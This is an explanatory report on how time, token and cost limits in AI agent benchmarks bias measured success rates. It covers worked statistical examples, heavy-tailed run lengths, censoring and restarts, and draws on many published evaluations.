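# Time limits in AI agent evaluations: how they bias success rates, and whether random limits would remove the bias

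## What happens when an agent reaches its limit during a test?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, picks the next action, and repeats this until it submits its work or gives up. Companies, governments and academics measure agents by setting them tasks with clear success criteria and counting how often they pass. Most of these evaluations also limit how long the agent may work, and the evaluator usually marks an attempt that reaches the limit as a failure. Some of those attempts would have succeeded with more time, so the measured success rate is lower than it would be without a limit. Repeating the test under the same limit does not remove this bias. One possible remedy comes from Monte Carlo methods, which estimate quantities by random sampling. The evaluator would set a random limit for each attempt and give extra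 weight to long successes that finish within it.

Most of the terms used here come from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success, and a grader is the logic that scores the result. The agent harness is the software that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls, so testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. A separate evaluation harness assigns the tasks, records what happens and grades the results. Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial, but this report uses the word "run". A run lasts from the first instruction until the agent stops or something stops it. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat runs and report the proportion that succeed.

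The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes an evaluation harness named Inspect. *Setting Limits*, part of Inspect's documentation, gives two reasons to stop a run. A model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of finishing, and it can start a command that takes extremely long or never returns. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) had to plan for such hangs because the experiment deliberately broke the link between agents and their tools. Some requests vanished without an error message, so an agent could have waited forever for a reply. Each task therefore had a limit of 3,000 seconds and a cap of 25 to 40 rounds, depending on the harness.

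The cost of running agents is another concern. On version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of tasks that agents solve on a computer's command line, Claude Sonnet 5's leaderboard entry used 21.6 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) by the benchmark's count, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Agents can also waste time. Terminal-Bench (2026), which announced a contest with no timeouts in June, criticises agents for running all of a project's tests when a few relevant ones would be enough. Running them all can take much longer than 20 minutes.

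### What a limit counts

A wall-clock limit is the easiest to state. In Inspect's example, each run gets 15 minutes, and any one command gets at most 3, so that a single bad command can't use up the whole run. But the clock keeps going while the agent waits for a busy server, so how much the agent can do before the limit depends partly on the machines. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Gian Segato reports that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the model's responses. Segato calls this observation anecdotal, and Anthropic had not formally measured the effect.

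Working time is an attempt to fix this. Inspect calculates it as clock time minus the time a run spends waiting for a connection to the model, for a retry after a failed request, or for a person to approve an action. This also excludes any work done in the background during a wait, so a run can last much longer than its working limit. UK AISI therefore advises evaluators to always set a clock limit as well, and gives the example of 10 minutes of working time with 30 minutes on the clock.

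Evaluators who count steps have to decide what a step is. In Inspect, a turn is one call to the model. A message is any entry in the conversation, including tool results, so one turn often produces several messages. A limit of 30 messages allows fewer than 15 turns if the model calls one tool per turn, because the opening instructions also count as messages. Neither measure depends on the speed of the machine, but both count a one-line reply the same as an hour of computation.

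When a test limits total tokens, each turn uses more of the limit than the one before, because the harness normally resends the whole conversation to the model every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, ten turns use about 55,000 tokens in total and twenty use about 210,000. Inspect lets the evaluator count only the model's output, which avoids the problem, or a weighted mix such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output. A cost limit is also a weighted mix, with the provider's prices as the weights, so a price change can push the same run over a $2.00 limit.

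Many evaluations set several limits, and a run ends as soon as it reaches one of them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow each run in *AGIBenchmark* up to 48 requests to the model, 64 tool calls, 98,304 written tokens and 22,440 seconds, a little over six hours. They derived the time limit from the slowest model in the test so that slow hardware would not usually lower a score.

Here, b is the limit and T is the run length, the amount a run would use if no limit stopped it. T is infinite for a run that would never end. If T is greater than b, the limit stops the run and the result is a timeout, even when the unit is tokens or dollars.

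The limit b is often chosen with little theory behind it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that task contributors to Terminal-Bench 2.0 set limits based on their own use of resources, and some of these limits were too tight. For version 2.1, the maintainers raised the tight ones to at least 1.5 times what a known correct solution needs. Even so, more than half of all failed runs on version 2.1 were timeouts. The share ranged from 18% under the Gemini CLI harness to 68% under Claude Code, but the harnesses ran different sets of models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

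### Four ways to treat a timeout

When an agent reaches its limit, evaluators usually record the run as a failure. Inspect still scores the run, but UK AISI notes that the score is "nearly always" incorrect. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes failure an explicit rule. Its agents have 50 minutes to write a program that finds a given kind of security flaw in source code, and a run passes only if the agent finished normally, however good the program was by then. Among the 4,360 failed runs analysed, running out of budget was the largest category, at 25.32%. The rule has little effect in *MorpheusAI* (2026), where agents build simulations of living tissue. It also counts timeouts as results and does not repeat those runs, but only 4 of 225 runs with one model and none of 375 with another reached its four-hour limit.

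An evaluator can instead exclude runs that time out. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday tasks such as planning trips and comparing products, with a limit of 3,000 seconds for each turn of the conversation. If an attempt times out, the evaluators exclude it and try again until one run completes without interruption. Repeating a run makes sense after a server crash, but repeating it after a timeout means that only runs short enough to fit the limit are counted. An agent that timed out on nine attempts and passed on the tenth would get full credit.

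Some studies drop timed-out runs less visibly. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) marks a late run as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission file, which looks like the strict rule. But its headline score is the median of the earliest five successful runs, which excludes timeouts, though the paper also reports success rates. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten what an agent has to reread, leaves runs that hit the time limit out of its comparisons of resource use.

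A third option is to grade the work the agent left behind. Zhu and colleagues score a stopped run from the final state of the simulated world and keep it in every denominator, so an agent that has made all the right bookings when its requests run out can still count as reaching the goal. If their own equipment fails, they rerun the test once instead. On Terminal-Bench, the grading code runs after the agent stops, according to Buchanan and colleagues, so an evaluator could grade timeouts there the same way. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) used Terminal-Bench but gave unfinished tasks a zero and kept all 89 tasks in the denominator.

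The last option is to record only what the evaluator knows, that T is greater than b. Statisticians call such an observation censored. In a medical study, for example, if a patient is still alive when the study ends, researchers know only that the patient's survival time exceeds the length of the study. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses censoring in an AI version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can have a small reward now or wait for a larger one. It records the first minute in which the agent announces that it is eating the marshmallow. An agent that hasn't done so by the end is censored at that point. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does the same with agents that reach step 20 without making a claim, the action that would end their episode. Both studies measure when an agent does something,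 which is what censoring was designed for. A benchmark that measures whether an agent succeeds needs more than a run length, because knowing that a run would have continued past b does not reveal how it would have ended.

### A limit as a rule of the contest

Buchanan and colleagues, who also tried limits up to 32 times the usual ones, describe a task as "a timed exam". In September 2025 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench had to decide how strictly to apply that idea, after a company called OpenBlock Labs submitted results for its agent OB-1 that seemed to put it at the top of the leaderboard. The maintainers found that the company had replaced the benchmark's time limits, most of which were 5 minutes, with a flat 30 minutes per task. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this raised the limit on 75 tasks, lowered it on 3 and left it unchanged on 2.

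The maintainers replaced the score with a footnote until the company resubmitted. They believed that OpenBlock Labs had acted in good faith, and compared the case to a student who may do better in an exam when given more time. They also rewrote their documentation and added a checklist for approving submissions. The notice went up on 9 September, and by the next day OB-1 was first again with new results under the correct limits. OpenBlock Labs' *OpenBlock reaches #1 on Terminal Bench with frontier agent OB-1* (2025) reports the new success rate as 59.0%. The maintainers' notice does not give the score under the flat 30 minutes, so this case does not show how much the extra time changed the result.

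Scoring a timeout as a failure seems right when the question is how often an agent solves a task within the limit. Agents can be compared only if they are tested under the same conditions, and if the limit is five minutes, an agent that needs six has failed. This success rate is different from how often the agent can solve the task at all. The success rate within b, written p_b, is the probability that a run succeeds at or before the limit b. The unlimited success rate, written p, is the probability that a run succeeds if nobody ever stops it. Scoring timeouts as failures is a good way to estimate p_b, but whether it is a good way to estimate p depends on the runs that the limit cut off.

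### Bias and variance, with a coin

Suppose someone wants to estimate how often a coin lands heads, without knowing that the true rate is 0.5. They flip it 100 times and use the share of heads as the estimate. One series of flips might give 0.46 and another 0.53, but over many series the estimates average 0.5. The estimate is therefore called unbiased, which means that its average error is zero, though a single estimate can still be far off. The variance measures how much the estimates scatter, as the average squared distance from their own average. For 100 fair flips it is 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025. Its square root, 0.05, is the size of a typical error.

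Now the experimenter works at a small table, and one flip in ten rolls off the edge. The experimenter records each of those flips as tails without looking for the coin, so only 45% of all flips are recorded as heads. The estimate has a bias, or average error, of −0.05. More flips don't remove it, and after a million the recorded share of heads will be very close to 0.45 instead of 0.5.

Leaving out the lost flips would work here, but only because this coin is equally likely to roll off whichever side it is going to show. We can't assume the same of agent runs, because an agent that runs for a long time may be stuck or may be making slow progress.

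Statisticians compare biased and unbiased estimates by their mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It equals the squared bias plus the variance. For the careless experimenter's 100 flips, it is 0.0025 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100, or about 0.0050. A careful colleague who retrieves every lost coin completes only 20 flips in the same afternoon. The colleague's estimate is unbiased, so its mean squared error is just its variance, 0.25 / 20 = 0.0125, and the careless method is better for one afternoon's work. After ten afternoons, the careful method is better. The careless experimenter has 1,000 flips and a mean squared error of about 0.0027, nearly all of it from bias, while the colleague has 200 flips and a mean squared error of 0.00125.

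## When is a score under a limit biased, and by how much?

Whether an agent's score under a limit is biased depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The careless experimenter was wrong to record lost flips as tails because the question was how often the coin lands heads. Doing so would have been correct if the question had been how often the coin lands heads and stays on the table.

A score's estimand is the quantity it should estimate. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) applies the term to agents and treats the stopping rule and resource limits as part of what is being tested, along with the model, its tools and its prompts. Under this definition, a benchmark with a 100-minute limit tests an agent that always stops after 100 minutes, and the score is an unbiased estimate of p_b. The score is biased when used as an estimate of p, the success rate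 without a limit, or of the success rate under a much longer limit.

### Leaderboards, buyers and safety evaluators

Leaderboards are mostly meant to measure p_b. Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* requires entrants to keep the default time limits, so the maintainers choose the limit b. Pinchuk tested agents at 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, arguing that producing a quick first model and improving it step by step are "different capabilities". Zhu and colleagues count a run that uses up its limit as "an observed failure, not a missing value". If their own equipment left any runs without a score, they would report two success rates, one counting those runs as failures and one counting them as successes, but none of their 1,080 runs was affected.

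Terminal-Bench has since moved towards the other question. To choose the eight-hour limit for version 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with a lot of spare time and computing power, then looked for a setting that did not affect the final scores. If no successful run would have needed longer than b, p_b equals p.

A buyer also cares about success before a deadline, but the buyer's deadline may be far from the benchmark's. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends plotting success against deadline and reporting the dollar cost per attempt and per verified success. On some tasks the deadline is part of the job. For example, a link with a countdown, or a prompt shown briefly while a computer starts, can disappear before a slow agent acts on it. Other buyers have a spending limit instead. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) marks a run on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges,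 as failed once its cumulative cost passes $0.80. The paper recommends applying such caps to the records of completed runs, so that the same runs can be scored under several caps.

Safety evaluators are the most likely to want p. When they test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, they can't assume that the attacker would stop it after 100 minutes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that results at both high and low compute matter, because success with a lot of compute shows what a well-funded group could do, and success with little compute shows how easily others could misuse the model. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that a score is only a lower bound if success is still rising when the evaluation stops. An evaluator who treats that lower bound as the model's full ability will underestimate the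 danger, which is a worse error than overestimating it.

### The size of the bias

Consider all the runs that would end in success if nobody stopped them. They make up a proportion p of all runs. Under a limit b, the evaluator sees a success only when one of these runs is no longer than b, so

p_b = p × P(T ≤ b | success) = p × (1 − P(T > b | success)).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(T > b | success) is the proportion of successful runs that would have taken longer than the limit. Subtracting p from both sides gives the bias:

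p_b − p = −p × P(T > b | success).

The bias is never positive, because counting timeouts as failures can only remove successes. It is zero only if every successful run finishes within the limit, or if the agent never succeeds even without a limit. An evaluator who wants the success rate within a larger limit B, instead of with no limit, can replace P(T > b | success) in the formula with P(b < T ≤ B | success).

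The formula does not include the number of runs or the lengths of failed runs. A run that was never going to succeed counts as zero whether it ends by itself or the limit ends it.

The timeout rate is a poor guide to the bias. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the 90-minute limit stopped 518 of the 660 unsolved runs (79%) while the agent was still working. Most of these runs were far from finishing. Their average partial credit was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, and a solved task needs at least 0.95. Some might still have succeeded with more time. The timeout rate is therefore only an upper limit on the bias, which would be that large only if every stopped run would have succeeded.

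*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports the same problem with token limits. The evaluators simulated success rates over a wide range of token limits, using runs collected with limits of 2.5 million and 5 million. For one model on Cybench, a much larger limit made almost no difference, even though the token use of passed and failed runs had at first made it seem that the limit was holding agents back.

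*AlphaDiana* (2026), which tests agents on reasoning problems with checkable answers, found some very long runs but again little loss from stopping earlier. It rescored the same attempts under 17 lower time limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one of these limits kept 99% or more of the original accuracy. Because the original attempts had a limit too, this shows only that the agents gained little shortly before that limit, not how many more attempts would have succeeded after it.

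The formula holds for each task separately, and the bias of a benchmark's average is the average of the biases on its tasks. AISI found that agents need more compute for cybersecurity and software tasks that take skilled people longer. A fixed limit therefore affects the longest tasks first, so a benchmark can have almost no bias on its easy half and a large bias on the rest.

This analysis assumes that a stopped run is the same as the first part of the run that would have happened without the limit, which may be false if the agent can see the clock. It also assumes that every timeout counts as a failure. If the evaluator grades whatever work the agent has left behind, some stopped runs pass and the score rises above p_b. It could even rise above p if agents tend to spoil correct work by carrying on. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues saw some models reach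 a correct answer and then abandon it in a later submission. Their main curves count a run as successful from its first correct submission onwards, whatever the agent does next, so the curves can never fall as the limit grows.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its runs if nobody stops it, so p = 0.60. No successful run takes less than 10 minutes, and beyond that point the proportion of successful runs longer than t is

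P(T > t | success) = (t / 10 min)^(−0.7).

Failed runs follow the same rule, with 37 minutes in place of 10. Half of the successful runs end within 27 minutes, while half of the failed runs take more than about 100, because the agent keeps trying things that don't work. These numbers are invented, and we would need data from real agents to know whether their run lengths follow this pattern.

Now the evaluator sets a limit of b = 100 minutes. Since 10^(−0.7) is about 0.20, one in five of the runs that would succeed without a limit needs more than 100 minutes. The score is therefore 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, and the bias is −0.12. Half of the runs that would fail without a limit are also still going at 100 minutes, so 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.50, or 32%, of all runs time out. A limit ten times as long would give a score of 0.576, which is still too low by 0.024.

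| Limit b | Score p_b | Bias | Timeouts | Success rate if timeouts are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 0.322 | −0.278 | 68% | 1.00 |
| 100 min | 0.480 | −0.120 | 32% | 0.71 |
| 300 min | 0.545 | −0.055 | 15% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 min | 0.576 | −0.024 | 6% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 min | 0.595 | −0.005 | 1% | 0.60 |

With 100 runs and the 100-minute limit, the typical random error of the score is 0.05. With 10,000 runs it is 0.005, so the evaluator can report 0.48 confidently, and readers will mistake it for p. With 18 runs, fewer than many evaluations use, the bias is already larger than the typical random error.

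The longer limit isn't better for everyone. With the 100-minute limit, an average run takes 58 minutes, and dividing by the success rate gives about 120 minutes of agent time per success. With the 1,000-minute limit, the average run takes 164 minutes and each success costs about 284. A buyer who pays by the minute, can recognise a correct result and can simply start again after a failure should choose the shorter limit, even though the score under it is lower. (This treats repeated attempts as independent, which is generous if the agent keeps making the same mistake.)

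### Heavy tails and longer limits

A longer limit reduces the bias, but how much depends on the tail of the successful runs, meaning the few that take much longer than the rest. The tail in the example is heavy. The chance that a successful run takes longer than t falls only as t^(−α), where the tail exponent α is 0.7. Halving the bias therefore requires multiplying the limit by 2^(1/α), or about 2.7. Raising the limit from 100 to 269 minutes cuts the bias from 0.12 to 0.06, and halving it again requires a limit of 725 minutes. Reducing the bias to 0.01 requires about 3,470 minutes, or 58 hours, per run.

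Each halving would require a limit 1.4 times as long if α were 2, and four times as long if α were 0.5.

The bias shrinks much faster if the tail is exponential, meaning that a run has the same chance of ending in the next minute however long it has already lasted. If 20% of successful runs still exceeded 100 minutes, the score under a 100-minute limit would again be 0.48, but each extra 43 minutes would halve the bias. A 200-minute limit would reduce the bias as much as a 1,000-minute limit does in the heavy-tailed case, and reducing it to 0.01 would take a limit of 254 minutes rather than 58 hours.

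The difference arises because, with the heavy tail, the longer a successful run has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. A successful run still going after 100 minutes has an even chance of finishing within the next 169 minutes, but one still going after 1,000 minutes needs almost 1,700 more for the same chance. With the exponential tail, the figure is 43 minutes in both cases.

A heavy tail also makes it easy to stop raising the limit too soon. An evaluator who raises it from 1,000 to 1,100 minutes will see the score rise by 0.15 percentage points and may well conclude that the curve is flat, though the remaining bias is more than 14 times that gain. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this by measuring growth per tenfold increase in tokens, estimated from the last doubling before the limit. They call the remaining growth weak when it is below one percentage point. Applied to minutes in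 the worked example, their measure is about five points at 1,000 minutes, so the curve is still rising. It would fall below one point at around 9,800 minutes, nearly a week, when about half a percentage point of bias would remain.

### Leaving timeouts out

Scoring timeouts as failures makes the estimate of p too low, but leaving them out can also bias it. In the worked example, 68% of runs finish within 100 minutes and 48% of all runs succeed within that time, so the success rate among finished runs is 0.48 / 0.68, or 0.71. This is higher than p because the failed runs are slower, so the limit removes a larger share of them.

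The 30-minute limit biases the score so much that the agent appears perfect. No failed run ends before 37 minutes, so every run that finishes in time is a success.

At 100 minutes, leaving timeouts out gives 0.71, which is slightly nearer to the true 0.60 than the 0.48 from scoring them as failures, but the evaluator can't tell this from the score. Scoring timeouts as failures can only lower the estimate of p, whereas leaving them out can raise or lower it. If the agent tended to fail quickly and succeed slowly, leaving timeouts out would remove more successes than failures. If we swap the two tails in the example so that successes are the slow runs, the success rate among finished runs is 0.48, while the true rate is still 0.60. Agents do sometimes fail quickly. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* reports that 19% of unsolved runs ended because the agent stopped by itself, often because it wrongly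 believed it had finished.

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two methods can differ. It tests coding agents that work for a simulated user with particular needs, such as a shop owner who can't install software. To pass, an agent has to produce working code and meet the user's requirements within the time limit, and a timeout scores zero. The best result is 48% of 100 tasks. The paper also gives pass rates for only the tasks that each model finished in time at every reasoning-effort setting. At the highest setting, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 77.4% of 31 such tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.7% of seven. At a lower setting, each passed 39% of the full set.

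Wang and colleagues warn against taking the higher figures as the models' true ability. They write that "completion is a selection criterion", because the tasks a model finishes may be easier or better suited to it than the ones that time out. Each model also finished a different set of tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. A single task moves the Opus figure by 14 points. Wang and colleagues keep the pass rate over all tasks as their main result.

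*PersonaCodeBench* does leave some timeouts unscored, for a better reason. It times the preparation of the test environment, the agent's session and the final checks separately. Only running out of time in the session counts as a failure, while a timeout in the preparation or the checks counts as an equipment error. A slow start-up has nothing to do with how good the agent is. I am less sure about the checks, since an agent that writes slow code could cause the delay.

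An average can also end up covering only finished runs when unfinished runs have nothing to grade. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of runs ran out of resources before submitting a solution and therefore have no score. An average score there can only describe the other 80.7%, so it helps that the paper reports completion separately.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes a third approach and treats runs that reach a step limit as censored. It argues that because the evaluator fixed the limit in advance, the stop adds no information about the outcome beyond what the run had already shown. This is a good reason to call the outcome unknown, but it does not justify leaving the run out, because the run is already known to be long, and long runs can have a different chance of success. In the worked example, a run still going at 100 minutes has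 a 38% chance of eventual success, compared with 60% for a run that is just starting and 71% for one that finished in time.

### Equal ability, different speed

A limit can also rank one agent above another that is equally able. Suppose agent A is the one in the worked example, and agent B has the same success rate without a limit, 0.60, but takes three times as long on everything. Under the 100-minute limit, A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.34. A reader of the leaderboard would probably conclude from this gap of 14 percentage points that A can solve problems that B can't. With a 1,000-minute limit, the gap is under 3 points.

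Being three times slower has the same effect as having a third of the time limit. Under a wall-clock limit, a slower server would produce the same gap as a slower model. Buchanan and colleagues measured a gap of about 20 points between two harnesses running the same model, and most of that gap came from speed.

If B is also the more capable agent, the limit can rank the two in the wrong order. If B's success rate without a limit is 0.70 and it is still three times slower, it scores 0.40 at 100 minutes, behind A's 0.48, but 0.64 at 1,000 minutes, ahead of A's 0.576. B overtakes A at a limit of about 235 minutes.

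*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 real agents on 48 computer science research tasks and calculated how they would have ranked under different spending limits per run, counting any run still going at the limit as having submitted nothing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest limits and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest. DeepSeek's lead is uncertain because its recorded costs are only lower bounds and the result depends on how the evaluators price its tokens.

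Speed and ability are hard to separate in practice, because the same limit can stop one agent often and another never. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), where agents design the physical layout of analog circuits, GLM-5.3 Flash reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. The time limit therefore did not bias Astra's score, but its bias on GLM's could be anything from zero to a large part of the gap between the two scores. Anthropic similarly says that tight limits on computing resources favour agents that work efficiently, while generous limits favour agents that use everything available. It considers both worth testing, as long as the evaluator says which one the score represents.

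## Are agent run lengths heavy-tailed?

The worked example assumes that the chance of a run exceeding t falls as t^(−0.7), but nobody seems to have published a fitted tail exponent for real agent runs. Researchers mostly report medians, percentiles and comparisons of the slowest run with a typical one. These figures show that a few runs take far longer than the rest, but they don't establish that the tail follows a power law. Log-normal run lengths, whose logarithms follow a bell curve, can be just as uneven, yet the chance of exceeding t eventually falls faster than any power of t.

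The exponent α affects how much compute an evaluation needs as well as its bias. If α is 1 or less, the mean run length is infinite. The average then does not converge as more runs are added, because occasionally a new run is longer than all the earlier ones combined. The agent in the worked example has such a tail, so an evaluator could not plan how much compute would let every run finish.

### One task, many runs

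Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. On the same problem, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as many. *TokenCast* (2026) repeated 48 tasks 8 or 16 times each and also found a wide spread, but even 16 runs per task are too few to show the shape of the tail.

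Engineers who train agents by reinforcement learning have studied slow runs more closely, because slow runs leave their machines idle. In one common method, a model attempts the same task several times in parallel and learns by comparing the results, so it can't learn from a group of runs until the slowest one finishes. *Pacemaker* (2026) describes a group of eight in which seven runs finished within 148 seconds and the last took 470. When 5% of runs are still going, only 66% of such groups are complete (0.95^8). In a training step from the same paper that needed 64 groups, the first 48 were ready after 314 seconds and the last after 501.

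In *Heddle* (2026), the slowest run took more than four times as long as the median. Ratios like this are weak evidence of a heavy tail, because the slowest of eight runs would take about four times the median on average even if run lengths followed an exponential distribution, which has a light tail.

One response is to stop the slowest runs. *TAILROLL* (2026) cut the time for this phase of training by 19% to 25% in a small test on competition mathematics, without lowering the model's reward. The reward fell in another case, and the paper suggests that overly aggressive stopping may have removed long runs that were still useful for learning.

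*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) has the largest set of repetitions, with 100 single chat replies to each of 1,000 prompts. The 99th percentile of reply length was, on average, almost 11 times the median. An exponential distribution passed a test of fit for 11% of the prompts and a log-normal for 60%. The log-t distribution, whose tail is even heavier than a power law's, did best at 93%. With 100 replies per prompt, only about one lies beyond the 99th percentile, so the test mostly checks the bulk of the distribution. The lengths of agent runs may also follow a different distribution, because each run consists of many replies and tool calls.

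### Many tasks pooled together

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. A request, the closest thing in these data to a run, is everything the agent does in response to one instruction. The median request took 38 seconds, the 90th percentile was 6.4 minutes and the 99th was 44 minutes.

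*TraceLab* calls session length heavy-tailed, but a log-normal matches the request times well. A log-normal fitted to the median and the 90th percentile predicts a 99th percentile of 42 minutes and a mean of 3.2 minutes. The measured mean is 4.3 minutes, so the longest requests may be longer than a log-normal predicts, but the published percentiles aren't enough to tell.

Pooling runs across tasks can also mislead about whether failed or successful runs are longer. On two versions of the SWE-bench software benchmark, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for every agent tested. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same when it compared each agent's runs across tasks. But when it compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer. All 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks, which they also fail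 more often. The slow failures in the worked example are therefore realistic for a whole benchmark, but may be wrong for a single task.

### Searches that go wrong early

Heavy tails on a single problem are well documented for constraint solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a set of rules. A backtracking solver sets one variable at a time and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran such solvers up to 10,000 times on the same problem, with each solver choosing at random between equally promising options.

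One problem was to complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000. On a school timetable, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% had not finished after a million. The fitted tail exponents ranged from 0.10 to 0.67 over eight cases, all low enough to imply an infinite mean. (Strictly, the search space is finite, so the power law has to stop somewhere, but the solvers rarely get that far.)

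Gomes and colleagues attribute this to a few variables that largely determine the rest. A solver finishes quickly if it sets these correctly at the start. Otherwise, it can spend a very long time trying combinations of the other variables, none of which can work.

This can produce a power law. Suppose each extra level of depth doubles the time it takes to search a dead end but multiplies the chance that it traps the solver by 0.62. Doubling t then multiplies the chance of exceeding it by 0.62, which is about 2^(−0.7), so α is about 0.7.

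Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails on problems without a solution, on some easy problems, or with a local search method, which starts from a complete guess and keeps adjusting it. On a logistics problem, a solver that works out which earlier choice caused a contradiction had a lighter tail than one that doesn't (an exponent of 0.67, against 0.36). Being able to undo an early mistake seems to make the tail lighter.

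Restarting the solver can remedy this kind of tail. If the solver restarts after a fixed number of backtracks and each attempt fails with probability q, the chance that k attempts all fail is q^k, so the tail becomes exponential. On the logistics problem, the original deterministic solver took 108 minutes, while random restarts took 95 seconds on average. Restarting after 16 backtracks worked best, averaging 1,861 backtracks in total even though only 0.9% of attempts succeeded. The average total was 13,456 with restarts after 250 backtracks and 147,816 with restarts after 4. Restarts can also help with other long tails. Wörz and Lorenz conjectured that the run times of one local-search solver are log-normal, and proved that restarts are useful for a broad class of long-tailed algorithms.

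In the worked example, a single run has a 42% chance of not succeeding within 1,000 minutes. Restarting every 100 minutes, and after every failure, lowers that chance to at most 0.52^10, or 0.14%. This again assumes that attempts are independent and successes are recognisable. It also measures how often the agent succeeds when it gets as many attempts as fit into the time, which is different from p.

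Agents show signs of getting trapped in a similar way. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that an agent's opening steps strongly predict whether it will succeed. It describes one agent that skipped exploring the code and entered a loop it never escaped. Bai and colleagues found that in expensive runs, agents repeatedly view and edit the same files. But an agent can abandon a bad plan without trying every version of it, so we can't assume that the solvers' exponents apply to agents.

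### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Run lengths pooled across tasks can have a heavy tail even if no single task's run lengths do. Suppose that each task's run lengths have an exponential tail, and that the mean run length is 10 minutes on 80% of tasks, 100 minutes on 16%, 1,000 minutes on 3.2%, and so on, with each mean ten times as long and a fifth as common as the one before.

| Time t | Runs longer than t on a task with a mean of 100 min | Runs longer than t in the whole pool |
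|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 90% | 48% |
| 100 min | 37% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 min | 0.005% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 min | practically none | 0.38% |

In the pool, the number of runs still going falls to a fifth with every tenfold increase in time, which corresponds to a power law with α = 0.7. In a real benchmark, the power law ends soon after the mean run length of the hardest task.

The same mathematics can apply within a task if some runs take a slower path than others. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* proves a version for chat replies. If the chance p of stopping at each token differs between replies, and its density near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), then reply lengths have a power-law tail with exponent α.

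An evaluator needs repeated runs of each task to tell whether run lengths are heavy-tailed within tasks or only across a mixture of them. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows this for a related question. Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk of failure per minute, can produce the same curve of success rate against human completion time as an agent that becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Under certain assumptions, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed distinguishes the two explanations.

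This idea also applies to run lengths. In the pool above, if one run lasts more than 1,000 minutes, a second run on the same task has a 58% chance of doing so too. If every task had the same heavy tail as the pool, the chance would be only 1.9%. The difference matters because restarting does not help on a task with an exponential tail. For a mixture of such tasks, allowing longer limits on the hard ones makes more sense.

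### Tokens needed and human task time

Tasks differ greatly in how much work they require. In July 2026, AISI published the fewest tokens that any observed agent had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. This minimum grows as a power of the time a skilled person needs, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI also gives examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task. That is faster growth than the exponent implies, so these examples are probably only loose orders of magnitude. Tasks vary a lot around the trend, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

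We can combine this with the tail exponent of human task times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates an exponent of 1.34 for GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For METR's tasks above four hours, it finds 1.31 when weighting each task by its length. If each task counts once, as in a benchmark average, the exponent is 2.31. Dividing 1.34 and 2.31 by 0.7 to 1.0 gives a tail exponent for the minimum number of tokens of about 1.3 to 1.9 for tasks like GDPval's and 2.3 to 3.3 for tasks like METR's.

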